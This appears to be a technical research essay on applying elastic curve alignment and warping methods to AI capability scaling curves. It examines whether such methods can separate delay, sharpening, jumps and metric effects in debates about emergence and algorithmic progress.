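*Precise Matching of PL Curves in R^N* proves that if two rising curves have the same total rise, a sequence of warps can bring one arbitrarily close to the other. Geometrically, Grasmair (2022) notes in *A square root velocity framework for curves of bounded variation* that two curves are equivalent exactly when they become identical after each is retimed to move at constant speed. Every curve that rises from 0 to 1 becomes the same straight line at constant speed, so all such curves are equivalent.

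A curve that climbs from 0 to 1 without pausing is itself a warp, so aligning it to a straight line moves all of its shape into the warp. *Simulation of warping processes with applications to temperature data* (2026) uses the fact that such curves are warps to generate random warps from cumulative distribution functions, which also climb from 0 to 1.

### A delay and a sharpening

Two pairs of curves show how this affects the dispute about emergence. All four curves start at a score of 0, rise in a straight line to 1 and stay there. In the delay pair, the second curve makes the same rise 0.4 further along the horizontal axis. In the sharpening pair, both rises have the same midpoint, but one is five times as steep as the other.

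| Pair | One curve climbs over | The other climbs over | Amplitude distance | Phase distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0 | 0.44 radians (25°) |
| Sharpening | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 | 0.46 radians (27°) |

The phase distances come from the warps that match the ramps. For the delay pair, the warp sends the stretch from 0 to 0.2 onto the stretch from 0 to 0.6, the ramp onto the ramp, and the last 0.7 of the axis onto the last 0.3. A straight piece of warp that sends a stretch of length $a$ onto one of length $b$ adds $\sqrt{ab}$ to the integral of $\sqrt{\gamma'}$, so the cosines of the two phase distances are

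$$
\sqrt{0.2\times0.6}+\sqrt{0.1\times0.1}+\sqrt{0.7\times0.3}\approx 0.905
$$

for the delay and

$$
\sqrt{0.45\times0.25}+\sqrt{0.1\times0.5}+\sqrt{0.45\times0.25}\approx 0.894
$$

for the sharpening. The small gap between them means nothing. If the later ramp in the delay pair began at 0.621 instead of 0.6, both phase distances would be 26.6°. Someone who saw only the two distances could not tell whether a new model family had learned the task later or five times more abruptly.

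Even these angles depend on a convention, because the scores don't determine the warp where the curves are flat, which is most of the axis. The table uses straight pieces of warp there, which give the smallest possible angle. A program that distorted the flat parts as much as possible would fit the curves equally well and report almost 84° for the delay and 77° for the sharpening. The angles also depend on how much of the axis the study covers. If a researcher doubled the length of the axis by adding models too small to score anything, the angles would fall to 14° and 18°, even though the climbs hadn't changed.

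The warp does distinguish the two pairs. Along the climb, its slope is 1 for the delay and 5 for the sharpening, when the gradual curve is warped to match the steep one. But for rising curves, the warp only matches the points where the two curves reach the same score. Dividing the width of the gradual ramp, 0.5, by that of the steep ramp, 0.1, gives the same factor of five without any alignment.

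### Steepness needs an axis

A different formula for the distance would not solve the problem. Any two curves that climb from 0 to 1 without pausing are warps of each other, so a quantity that stays the same under every warp must have the same value for both, and it can't depend on how steep either one is. This argument applies to every method that allows all warps and compares what they leave unchanged, not just to methods that use SRVFs.

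*Functional Registration and Local Variations* (Chakraborty and Panaretos, 2017) presents a different alignment method with the same limit. The method keeps a running total of how much a curve has moved up or down. Warps don't change the final total, but they change how it builds up along the axis, and the method uses this to estimate the warps. For a curve that climbs from 0 to 1, the running total is the curve itself.

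Chakraborty and Panaretos also construct an example in which timing and shape are impossible to tell apart. It starts with straight lines from the origin, each with a random slope. One warp, applied to a random half of the lines, makes each cover about 56% of its total change by the middle of the axis, and another makes the rest cover about 44%. The resulting curves could have one shape and two timings, or two shapes and no difference in timing. The data are identical in both cases, so a larger sample wouldn't help. Chakraborty and Panaretos prove that the true warps are identifiable if the unwarped curves are all multiples of a single shape and the warps average to the identity. Identifiability can fail if the curves include even one more independent shape.

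Steepness is the rise in score per unit of some axis, so changing the axis changes the steepness. When the parameter axis and its logarithm are each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, switching between them is a warp. The curve of three-digit addition scores gets steeper towards the largest model on the logarithmic axis, but flatter on the linear one. A measure that ignores all warps treats both plots as the same curve.

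Full alignment is useful when the measured axis has little meaning of its own. Marron and colleagues distinguish clock time from system time, which for a child is the pace of biological development. Warping makes sense in that case because researchers want to recover system time. Training compute does have meaning of its own, because developers pay for it and safety tests have to keep pace with it. It matters whether an ability goes from absent to reliable over a doubling of compute or over a thousandfold increase, and full alignment discards that information by design.

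### Jumps, which warps cannot remove

Warping cannot remove a true jump. A curve that goes directly from 0 to 1 never has a score of 0.5, and no continuous retiming can make it pass through 0.5. Across many training runs, the skipped values would appear as a gap between two clusters of scores. So a test that is unaffected by warping can, in principle, detect whether a curve jumps, but not whether it is steep.

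The SRVF can't provide that test. Srivastava and colleagues restrict their method to absolutely continuous curves, which one can rebuild by adding up their slopes. A step has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined. Its SRVF is therefore zero, and rebuilding the curve from it gives a flat line, as if the model had never improved. In practice, a program usually joins the measured scores with straight lines, which turns any jump into a steep rise before alignment begins.

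Grasmair extended the distance to curves with jumps, but in this extension a jump is equivalent to a continuous rise of the same height. The extension opens a gap in the axis wherever the curve jumps and draws a straight line across the gap. For a step from 0 to 1 at the middle of the axis, the gap runs from 0.25 to 0.75, so the result is the gradual curve from the sharpening pair. The squared distance between the step and that curve is 2 before warping, the same as for two ramps that don't overlap, and 0 after warping.

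Another obstacle is that researchers never see the whole curve. Economists have studied a similar problem in regression discontinuity studies, which use noisy data to look for a jump in outcomes at a known cutoff, such as the test score below which pupils have to attend summer school. *On Nonparametric Inference in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (Kamat, 2015) proved that, under the usual assumptions, no test can reliably detect such a jump. However large the sample or the jump, the chance of detecting it is no higher than the test's worst-case rate of false alarms, so a test that raises false alarms at most 5% of the time also finds real jumps at most 5% of the time.

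The proof starts with a population that has a jump at the cutoff and replaces the jump with a smooth relationship inside a tiny window, leaving everything else unchanged. If the window is small enough, a sample will almost never include anyone from it. The two populations then produce practically the same data, so a test must give the same result for both. The usual assumptions permit this because they require smoothness near the cutoff but don't set a minimum size for the smooth region or a maximum slope.

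Kamat proposes fixing those limits in advance for all the populations under consideration, which gives an existing test the correct rate of false alarms in large samples. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, extend the negative result to confidence intervals for the size of a jump. They also recommend restricting the possible curves, but warn that this may not be enough in practice. In their simulations, the usual test still raised too many false alarms under sensible restrictions, and it had very little power after they corrected for that.

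Capability curves are a harder case, because nobody knows in advance where the jump would be and there may be only a dozen models. Anyone who claims a jump first has to say how steep a continuous rise could plausibly be. That means setting a minimum transition width on a particular axis, so the claim again depends on the axis that full alignment discards.

### What amplitude still records

Amplitude keeps some information about a curve's shape. *Precise Matching of PL Curves in R^N* shows that if a curve changes direction a finite number of times, its class is determined by the ordered list of its rises and falls. Two curves with the same list are at distance zero, regardless of where each rise or fall happens or how long it takes. Warps can't remove a dip, so a curve that dips before improving differs in amplitude from one that only improves.

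Such dips do occur. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, produced eleven winning tasks. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on them, including one trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. On six of the tasks, scores fell and then rose as the models grew. One was Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was a good idea given its odds. The models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters scored 46.7%, 20.0%, 44.8% and 88.3%.

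In terms of amplitude, this is a fall of 26.7 points followed by a rise of 68.3. On another of the tasks, Repetitive Algebra, the same models scored 22.0%, 39.9%, 44.6% and 90.6%, a single rise of 68.6 points. If one curve only rises, by $R$, and another has falls that total $F$ and rises that total $U$, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives

$$
d_a^2 = F + \big(\sqrt{U}-\sqrt{R}\big)^2 .
$$

The warp can match rises with rises, but the falls have no counterpart. For these two tasks, the second term is almost zero, and nearly all of the distance, $\sqrt{26.7}\approx5.2$, comes from the dip.

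Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models had learned to judge the bet by how it turned out, an easier task that interferes with the intended one. They call this explanation speculative. The dip in PaLM's scores also depends on the smallest model, which was trained on 40 billion tokens, compared with 780 billion for the other three. From 8 billion parameters upwards, the scores only rise.

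The list of rises and falls is more informative than the label "U-shaped". *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that on three tasks with that label, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. On one of them, Memo Trap, scores fell by 23.6 points and recovered only 9.2. The sizes of the fall and recovery distinguish Memo Trap from Hindsight Neglect, where the recovery was much larger than the fall.

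Unfortunately, amplitude also includes chance dips. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports scores for eight InternVL models, which handle both images and text, on questions about the mechanics of materials. From smallest to largest, they scored 27.6%, 48.3%, 44.8%, 31.0%, 51.7%, 58.6%, 62.1% and 27.6%. All are multiples of 1/29, which suggests there were only 29 questions. If so, the drop from 48.3% to 44.8% amounts to a single question, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points. The last drop, of 34.5 points, is almost three standard errors of the difference, which on its own would be fairly strong evidence of a real decline. But it is a striking case from a study that made 9,768 comparisons in which one model was at least twice as large as the other, and the larger model did worse in 3.3% of them.

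Adding more checkpoints makes this worse. Suppose a score climbs from 0 to 100 and then, over the next 100 checkpoints, alternately rises and falls by one point. The wobble adds 50 points of rises and 50 of falls. The curve's distance from a clean rise to 100 is 7.4, which is larger than the distance produced by the dip in Hindsight Neglect. Chakraborty and Panaretos recommend smoothing noisy curves before aligning them, which removes such wobbles but also widens steep rises and can erase a short dip.

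Averaging over questions can also hide dips. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. The average score stayed flat at first and then rose sharply. Sorting the questions into ten groups by difficulty showed that scores on hard questions fell with scale and then recovered, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled out until scores on the easy questions began their second rise, close to where the average began to rise sharply.

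On one hard question, about which way heat doesn't flow, smaller models gave the right answer an average probability of 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and gave 29% to the option that would be correct without the "doesn't". Alignment would show a single rise in the average score but real differences in amplitude between the groups. The sorting may exaggerate the dips, though, because Wu and Lo define hard questions as those on which the models below the threshold did worst. The hardest group therefore also includes questions that those models got wrong partly by chance.

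The scoring rule can determine whether a curve dips at all. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found that more capable models scored better under one standard rule and worse under another when both were applied to the same outputs.

### Aligning slopes instead of scores

Growth researchers avoid part of the problem by aligning growth velocity instead of height. The same idea works for capability curves, at least on paper. If a score rises once, its slope climbs from zero to a peak and then returns to zero. The slope curve has a rise and a fall, and both are as large as its peak height $h$. The rising-curve result applies to each of them separately, so the amplitude distance between two such slope curves is

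$$
\sqrt{2}\,\big|\sqrt{h_1}-\sqrt{h_2}\big| .
$$

This formula also gives the 0.586 between the triangular peaks of heights 1 and 2 in the previous section.

The straight ramps don't suit this method because their slopes jump. We can instead use S-shaped curves over the same intervals, with slopes that form triangles. Each triangle's area is the total rise of 1, so a triangle of width 0.1 has height 20 and one of width 0.5 has height 4. The distance for the sharpening pair is now $\sqrt2\,(\sqrt{20}-\sqrt4)\approx3.5$. The distance for the delay pair is still 0, because both triangles have height 20. Slope alignment therefore distinguishes sharpening from delay, which score alignment could not do.

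Slope alignment can still confuse some families, because the peak slope depends on the total rise as well as the width. For example, a family that gains 0.5 over a tenth of the axis and one that gains 1 over a fifth both have a peak slope of 10, so slope alignment puts them at distance zero. An analyst would have to report the total rise separately.

The aligned curves also can no longer be read as scores. Warping a slope curve changes its width but not its height, so it changes the area underneath. Stretching the triangle of height 20 to a width of 0.5 gives it an area of 5, which would mean a score of 500%.

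The biggest practical difficulty is estimating slopes. Suppose a developer trains ten models, spaced 0.11 apart along the axis. The steep curve's whole climb fits between the fifth and sixth models, so its steepest measurable slope is 9 instead of 20. The gradual curve's measured peak is 3.6 instead of 4. The estimated distance between the curves is 1.6, less than half the true value. If the steep climb comes slightly earlier, with its midpoint on the fifth model, it is split between two neighbouring gaps. Its measured peak drops to 4.5, and the estimated distance drops to 0.3. Slope alignment is supposed to ignore delays, yet a shift of 0.056 along the axis nearly eliminates the estimated distance between two curves whose steepness differs fivefold.

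Closer spacing solves that problem but amplifies the noise. If two neighbouring scores have independent standard errors of $\sigma$ and are $\delta$ apart on the axis, the slope between them has a standard error of $\sqrt2\,\sigma/\delta$. With 101 checkpoints and a test of 100 questions, this error is about 7 when the score is near 50%, while the gradual curve's true peak slope is only 4. Reducing the error to 1 would take 5,000 questions at every checkpoint. Fewer questions are needed if neighbouring checkpoints are tested on the same ones, because some of their errors then cancel. Smoothing also helps, but it lowers sharp peaks more than broad ones, which shrinks the difference the analyst wants to measure.

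Slope alignment detects steepness only because it accepts the axis as given, so the choice of axis affects the result. For curves with a single rise, the method compares only the peak slopes, which an analyst could compare without alignment. It would be more useful for scores that rise in several stages, where it could match the stages before comparing their slopes. Each stage would then need enough models or checkpoints to show its steepness.

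## When a higher score and an earlier arrival are the same fact

Even on a fixed axis, one can't always tell whether one curve is higher than another or earlier. Suppose one model family gains 20 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and a second gains at the same constant rate but always scores 10 points more. The second family reaches every score with about a third of the compute, which puts it half a unit ahead on the logarithmic axis. Marron and colleagues use parallel lines like these to show that the same difference can count entirely as height, entirely as timing, or as any mixture of the two.

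Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited observations would determine it. The split between height and timing isn't identifiable for parallel lines, because every mixture of the two predicts the same data. More test questions or more models would only measure the same two lines more precisely. Choosing between the explanations requires an outside assumption or a part of the curves that isn't straight. Marron and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in weather records, where it seems to be a matter of intuition whether spring came late or the whole year was cold.

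### Power laws, floors and ceilings

Pretraining loss has the same problem when both axes are logarithmic. In many experiments, the reducible loss (the part that more training could still remove) falls as a power of the compute $C$:

$$
L = A\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad \ln L = \ln A - \alpha \ln C .
$$

The second form is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. Now suppose that better data or a better design multiplies the reducible loss by a constant $k$ below 1. Then

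$$
k\,A\,C^{-\alpha} = A\,\big(k^{-1/\alpha}\,C\big)^{-\alpha},
$$

which is the loss that the old method would reach with $k^{-1/\alpha}$ times the compute. The improvement is therefore also a shift of $\ln(1/k)/\alpha$ along the axis of $\ln C$. If $\alpha=0.05$, a 10% cut in reducible loss is a shift of $0.105/0.05\approx2.1$, which equals about 8.2 times the compute.

The equivalent increase in compute depends heavily on the exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures an exponent of 0.093 on small models and reports that DeepMind's Chinchilla study found 0.154 with different data. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues for one sixth, or about 0.167. With these exponents, the same 10% cut is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.1, 2.0 and 1.9, respectively.

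Total loss includes an irreducible part, or floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. A horizontal shift leaves the floor unchanged, but a 10% cut in total loss everywhere would lower it, so the two can be told apart. Gundlach and colleagues use a floor of 1.9. With that floor and their exponent, cutting total loss by 10% takes about 8 times the compute when the reducible loss is 2.5, and about 40 times when it is 1.0. Once the reducible loss is below 0.21, no amount of compute is enough. However, an improvement that multiplies only the reducible loss still looks the same as a shift, however far the curve extends.

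Test scores have a floor and a ceiling. In the invented example below, the old family's score follows an S-shaped curve against the base-10 logarithm of compute. The last two columns show two possible improvements. One adds 10 points everywhere, and the other shifts the same curve 0.4 units earlier, so that reaching each score takes 2.5 times less compute.

| Log compute | Old score | 10 points higher | 0.4 units earlier |
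|---|---|---|---|
| 19.0 | 4.7 | 14.7 | 6.9 |
| 21.5 | 37.8 | 47.8 | 47.5 |
| 22.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| 22.5 | 62.2 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| 25.0 | 95.3 | 105.3 | 96.8 |

In the middle of the curve, the two improvements differ by at most 1.2 points, while a test of 100 questions has a standard error of about 5. Unlimited data would reveal a slight bend there, but in a real study the two lines would look parallel. At the bottom the improvements differ by 8 points, and at the top the vertical improvement is impossible because it would push scores above the maximum. Telling the two apart therefore requires testing models that score near chance or near perfect, which developers have little reason to test closely.

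### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers who measure progress in AI usually settle the ambiguity by convention and report improvements as horizontal shifts. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the shift the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it as follows:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute $C$.
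2. Measure the score of such a model with the improvement added.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that would reach the second score without the improvement.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain is more than 20. A calculator raises a model's arithmetic score without moving the model along the compute axis, so it would be more natural to call this a vertical improvement. Converting improvements to compute gives them a common unit, but it doesn't show that Toolformer resembles a model trained with 20 times the compute in other respects. Davidson and colleagues warn that such enhancements often help only in particular domains. The conversion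 also fails if models without the improvement level off below the improved score, because then no $C'$ exists.

The same convention underlies estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a scaling law to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. In their equations, each year multiplies the reducible terms of the loss by a constant factor. Dividing the yearly rate of that fall by the scaling exponent gives the growth rate of "effective" model size and data. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. They left the floor out of most versions because their data couldn't estimate it well, though they say this hardly affects the halving time. They also tried versions in which progress changed the exponents. These predicted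 held-out results almost as well, so the historical record gave only weak evidence that progress had been a pure shift.

Dividing by the slope also magnifies any error in it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, which rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$
\text{capability} = k\ln(\text{compute}) + b .
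$$

Here $k$ is the slope, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms. They found that $b$ grew by 0.297 a year and that $k$ averaged 0.168. The progress can therefore be expressed as either a gain of 0.3 capability units a year at fixed compute, about half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or a yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}\approx6$. They took the slope from three families of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the family, the estimated capability gain ranged only from 0.26 to 0.40 units a year, but the estimated yearly fall in compute ranged from a factor of 4 to a factor of 20.

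*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the same division to the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given length falls by a factor of about 3.5 each year, but it takes the slope from only two model families. Policy analysts use such figures to judge how long a legal limit on training compute would stay effective. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of the yearly factor that range from 3 to 60.

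### When the lines are not parallel

When an improvement changes the slope of the curve, both the cut in loss and the shift in compute vary with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Given the transformer's exponent of 0.093, its reducible loss was about 17% lower than the LSTM's at the compute where the LSTM reached 3.4, and 27% lower where the LSTM reached 2.5.

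The usual shift-only model assumes that better algorithms give the same benefit at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that this model is wrong, because algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large training runs. It contrasts the model with an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them, so capabilities would stagnate if developers stopped adding compute.

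The evidence for changing slopes comes mainly from comparisons across different designs. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several refinements made to transformers since 2017, the exponent hardly changed. This fits Liu and Gore's hypothesis that the exponents of today's language models are fixed, and that data and design affect only the coefficients. If they are right, lower loss and earlier arrival are the same fact for many improvements to the loss of current models, though they say the hypothesis needs more testing. The comparison with LSTMs used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the much larger gains at modern scales are extrapolations.

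### One shape or two

Power laws are one case of a general problem. Chakraborty and Panaretos's theorem solves it when the unwarped curves are all multiples of one shape with no flat stretches and the warps average to the identity.

For each curve, the proof uses the fraction of total movement, up or down, completed by each point on the axis. Multiplying a curve by a constant doesn't change these fractions, so all the unwarped curves have the same fractions at the same points, and any differences in the observed curves' fractions must come from the warps. For example, suppose there are only two curves, and one has completed 25% of its movement at 0.4 and the other at 0.6. Since the warps average to the identity, the common shape must reach 25% at 0.5. Repeating this for every percentage recovers the shape and both warps.

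With a second independent shape, the fractions can differ even without warping. That is why the random straight lines in their counterexample allow two explanations. The two warps that retime the lines are

$$
f(t)=\frac{3t+t^2}{4}, \qquad g(t)=\frac{5t-t^2}{4}.
$$

Both warps go from 0 to 1 without turning back, and their average is exactly $t$, as the theorem requires. In Chakraborty and Panaretos's notation, the inverse of the warp acts on the line. Each observed curve is therefore its line's random slope times one of two functions:

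$$
u(t)=\frac{\sqrt{9+16t}-3}{2}, \qquad v(t)=\frac{5-\sqrt{25-16t}}{2}.
$$

Both functions end at 1, but halfway along the axis $u$ is 0.56 and $v$ is 0.44. Model families that all finish at 80 points would therefore have either 45 or 35 points at that point on the axis. The scores would be the same whether the families improved in a straight line at two different paces or had curves of two different shapes, $u$ and $v$, with no warping. Requiring the warps to average to the identity can't exclude the second explanation, because leaving every axis unchanged also meets that requirement.

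Many alignment programs penalize warps that move points far or bend sharply. Such penalties wouldn't rule out the warps in this example, which are smooth and move no point by more than a sixteenth of the axis. Chakraborty and Panaretos give a more general argument using data that are all straight lines. These could be unwarped lines, or they could be wavy curves, each straightened by its own warp. Infinitely many sets of wavy curves would work, and making the waves shallower can make the warps' movement and bending as small as one likes. A limit on movement or bending therefore never leaves just one explanation.

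A program that minimises the penalty would still return a single answer for these lines, that no warping took place, but only because the penalty favours small warps. If the curves really had been wavy, this answer would be wrong even though the fit was perfect. Knowing a landmark doesn't solve the problem either. For instance, knowing that every unwarped curve peaks at the middle of the axis fixes each warp at one point but leaves it free on both sides.

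The failure can be mild. In simulations, Chakraborty and Panaretos's method stayed fairly accurate when the curves departed only slightly from a single shape. Bauer, Scheipl and colleagues (2021), in *Registration for Incomplete Non-Gaussian Functional Data*, simulated curves with up to four independent shapes. The methods they tested recovered the warps and shapes more accurately when there were fewer shapes, even though the researchers gave each method the correct number. They note that restricting the warps can remove the ambiguity, and that knowledge of the subject should determine how strong the restrictions are. For capability curves, that could mean allowing only shifts in time.

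### Speed-ups that every curve shares

Srivastava and colleagues require the warps to average to the identity, which is an assumption about timing. They need it to choose one template, because retimed versions of a template all fit the curves equally well. The requirement also puts any speed-up that all the curves share into the template instead of the warps.

Suppose three model families reach half their final score at 22.0, 22.4 and 22.8 on a base-10 logarithmic compute axis. A better training method then cuts the compute they need to a quarter, which moves these points to 21.4, 21.8 and 22.2. If an analyst aligns the old curves by sliding them, the first family is 0.4 units early, the second is on time and the third is 0.4 units late. Aligning the new curves gives the same phases, so someone who compared only the phases would wrongly conclude that the new method had made no difference.

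The saving is still visible in the template's position, which moved from 22.4 to 21.8, as long as both analyses keep the original compute axis. Aligning all six curves together also shows it, with the template at 22.1 and each old version 0.6 units later than its replacement. Chakraborty and Panaretos point out that the average warp need not be the identity, as long as it is known. The data can't supply the average warp, so *Joint Registration and Conformal Prediction for Partially Observed Functional Data* (2025) describes the estimated warps as phases relative to the sample's own mean.

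Benchmark scores have a similar ambiguity. In the 2025 statistical model by Ho and colleagues, a score depends on the difference between an AI model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. If every AI model became more capable and every benchmark harder by the same amount, no score would change. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to zero and measure all other difficulties and capabilities relative to it.

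The choice of reference can even determine whether we measure any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, where it stays at a constant factor of two.

### Curves that end too early

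Standard elastic alignment fixes both ends of the axis, so it assumes that every curve covers the whole process. Capability curves often don't cover it all, because a family's largest model may still be improving when the data end.

Suppose family A climbs from 0 to 1 between 0.3 and 0.5 on the axis. Family B makes the same climb between 0.9 and 1.1, but the data end at 1.0, when B has completed only half its rise. The total rises are 1 and 0.5, so the amplitude distance is $\sqrt{1}-\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.29$. B differs from A only in timing, but the method treats the delay as a smaller gain. The distance would be 0.05 if the data ended when B had completed 90% of its rise, and 0.68 if they ended at 10%.

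Suppose a third family, C, climbs alongside B but levels off permanently at 0.5. Its data are identical to B's up to 1.0, so no method can tell the two apart without results from larger models. If the developers extended all three families to 1.1, B's distance from A would fall to zero and C's would stay at 0.29.

Missing data at the start of the axis cause a similar error. If a family's smallest model already scores 0.3, its measured rise to 1 is only 0.7, so its distance from a family whose scores start at 0 is 0.16.

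Bryner and Srivastava (2021), in *Shape Analysis of Functional Data with Elastic Partial Matching*, describe the same problem in growth data, where a fixed observation period can end at different stages of development for different children. A common workaround, which they call naive, stretches every curve to the same length. For capability curves, this would also give each family its own unit of compute. Their method instead lets a curve match only part of another, and it searches for the scaling and the warp together.

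When Bauer and colleagues applied the standard elastic program to simulated curves that stopped early, it stretched the area around one curve's peak implausibly far. Their own method lets warps end anywhere on the axis but penalizes changes in a curve's overall length. In their simulations, it performed almost as well when the cut-offs were severe as when they were mild.

Those curves had peaks, which help show how much of the process is missing. Curves that only rise have no peaks, and partial matching can then make the opposite mistake. If the method can leave part of the template unmatched without penalty, B and C both match the first half of A perfectly. The method would correctly report B as late, but it would also report C as late when C has stopped improving. A long plateau in C's data wouldn't prevent this, because a warp can squeeze the plateau into almost nothing. On the original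 compute axis, the same plateau would be good evidence that C had reached its limit.

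## How the choice of metric can pass for a change in timing

Scoring the same models' answers in two ways can produce one curve that rises early and another that rises late. A rule that gives credit only for perfect answers keeps scores low until a model makes very few mistakes, while a rule that gives partial credit shows the improvement sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues based their 2023 critique of emergence on this effect. Elastic alignment can't correct for it, because changing the scoring rule changes when a curve rises, just as a warp does.

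### From one token to a whole answer

The critique starts from the loss on each token of an answer, which Schaeffer and colleagues assume falls smoothly as models grow. They illustrate this with a power law in the number of parameters $N$, where $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants:

$$
\ell(N) = (N/c)^{-\alpha} .
$$

The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so that probability is $p = e^{-\ell}$. If an answer has $L$ tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, then

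$$
\text{accuracy} \approx p^L = \exp\!\big(-L\,(N/c)^{-\alpha}\big) .
$$

The table applies this to five-token answers. The model sizes are invented and follow from setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 and assuming that a model with 1 billion parameters gets half its tokens right.

| Parameters (billions) | Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Accuracy on five tokens | Average number of wrong tokens |
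|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 3.1% | 2.50 |
| 9.6 | 0.223 | 0.80 | 32.8% | 1.00 |
| 43 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 59.0% | 0.50 |
| 183 | 0.051 | 0.95 | 77.4% | 0.25 |

The smallest model gets half the tokens right but only one answer in 32. Accuracy also keeps climbing after the token probability begins to level off. Between the last two rows, the probability rises by 5 percentage points and accuracy by 18.

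On a logarithmic axis, the formula used by Schaeffer and colleagues makes the effect of the strict metric a pure delay, although they describe it as sharpness. Requiring $L$ correct tokens multiplies the loss by $L$, and multiplying a power law by a constant only shifts it, as with reducible loss. A model's accuracy on $L$ tokens therefore equals the single-token probability of a model $L^{1/\alpha}$ times smaller. In the example, that factor is $5^2=25$, so the five-token curve is the single-token curve moved 1.4 units to the right, with the same steepness. It looks steeper because a plot that begins at 1 billion parameters shows only the upper half of the single-token curve. According to the formula, the single-token probability climbs from 3.1% to 77.4% between 0.04 and 7.3 billion parameters.

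The power law can't hold for very small models, because random guessing gets one digit in ten right. The real single-token curve would flatten near 10%, so the two curves would not have exactly the same shape. Within the range where the formula holds, though, even shift-only alignment, which can slide a curve but not stretch it, would remove the whole effect of the metric.

### The evidence of 2023

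Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then made available to outside researchers, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They showed the models two worked examples, then asked them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. As model size increased, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. By this measure, the models improved gradually with size.

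Four models are little evidence for a claim about the shape of a curve. The largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, and neither metric has data between those two sizes. Berti and colleagues add that the edit-distance curves for some answer lengths are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues judged by eye how well the curves matched their formula, without error bounds or a statistical test.

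To look beyond GPT-3, Schaeffer and colleagues computed the emergence score $E$ across BIG-Bench. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics produced any possible case of emergence. In a list of cases that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% came from two metrics, exact string match and multiple choice grade. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. These counts fit the critique, but popular metrics would account for many of the cases anyway, so the 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, a few combinations may look emergent by chance.

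Google's LaMDA models allowed a more direct test, because BIG-Bench had published their outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's abilities seemed emergent under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from assigning 100% to the correct option. The sudden improvements disappeared. Berti and colleagues point out that this test covered only three tasks, one of which had not looked emergent even under the original metric.

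The last experiments deliberately produced sudden rises in image models, where nobody had reported them. In autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, the average squared error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters also improved smoothly when scored on single images, but abruptly when they got credit only for classifying a whole sequence correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can produce a sudden rise, but they can't establish that it did so in any particular language-model result.

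### Why alignment counts the metric as timing

Take a capability curve $f$ that climbs from 0 to 1 without pausing, over an axis that also runs from 0 to 1. Let $g$ convert each old score into a new one. Suppose $g$ is continuous and strictly increasing, with $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=1$. The rescored curve is then $g(f(t))$. Now define

$$
\gamma = f^{-1}\circ g\circ f .
$$

For a point $t$ on the axis, this takes the old score $f(t)$, converts it to the new score $g(f(t))$, and finds the point where the old curve had that value. It follows that

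$$
f(\gamma(t)) = f\big(f^{-1}(g(f(t)))\big) = g(f(t)) .
$$

$\gamma$ is a warp because it combines three increasing functions and keeps both ends of the axis fixed. The rescored curve is the old curve with different timing, so the amplitude distance between them is zero.

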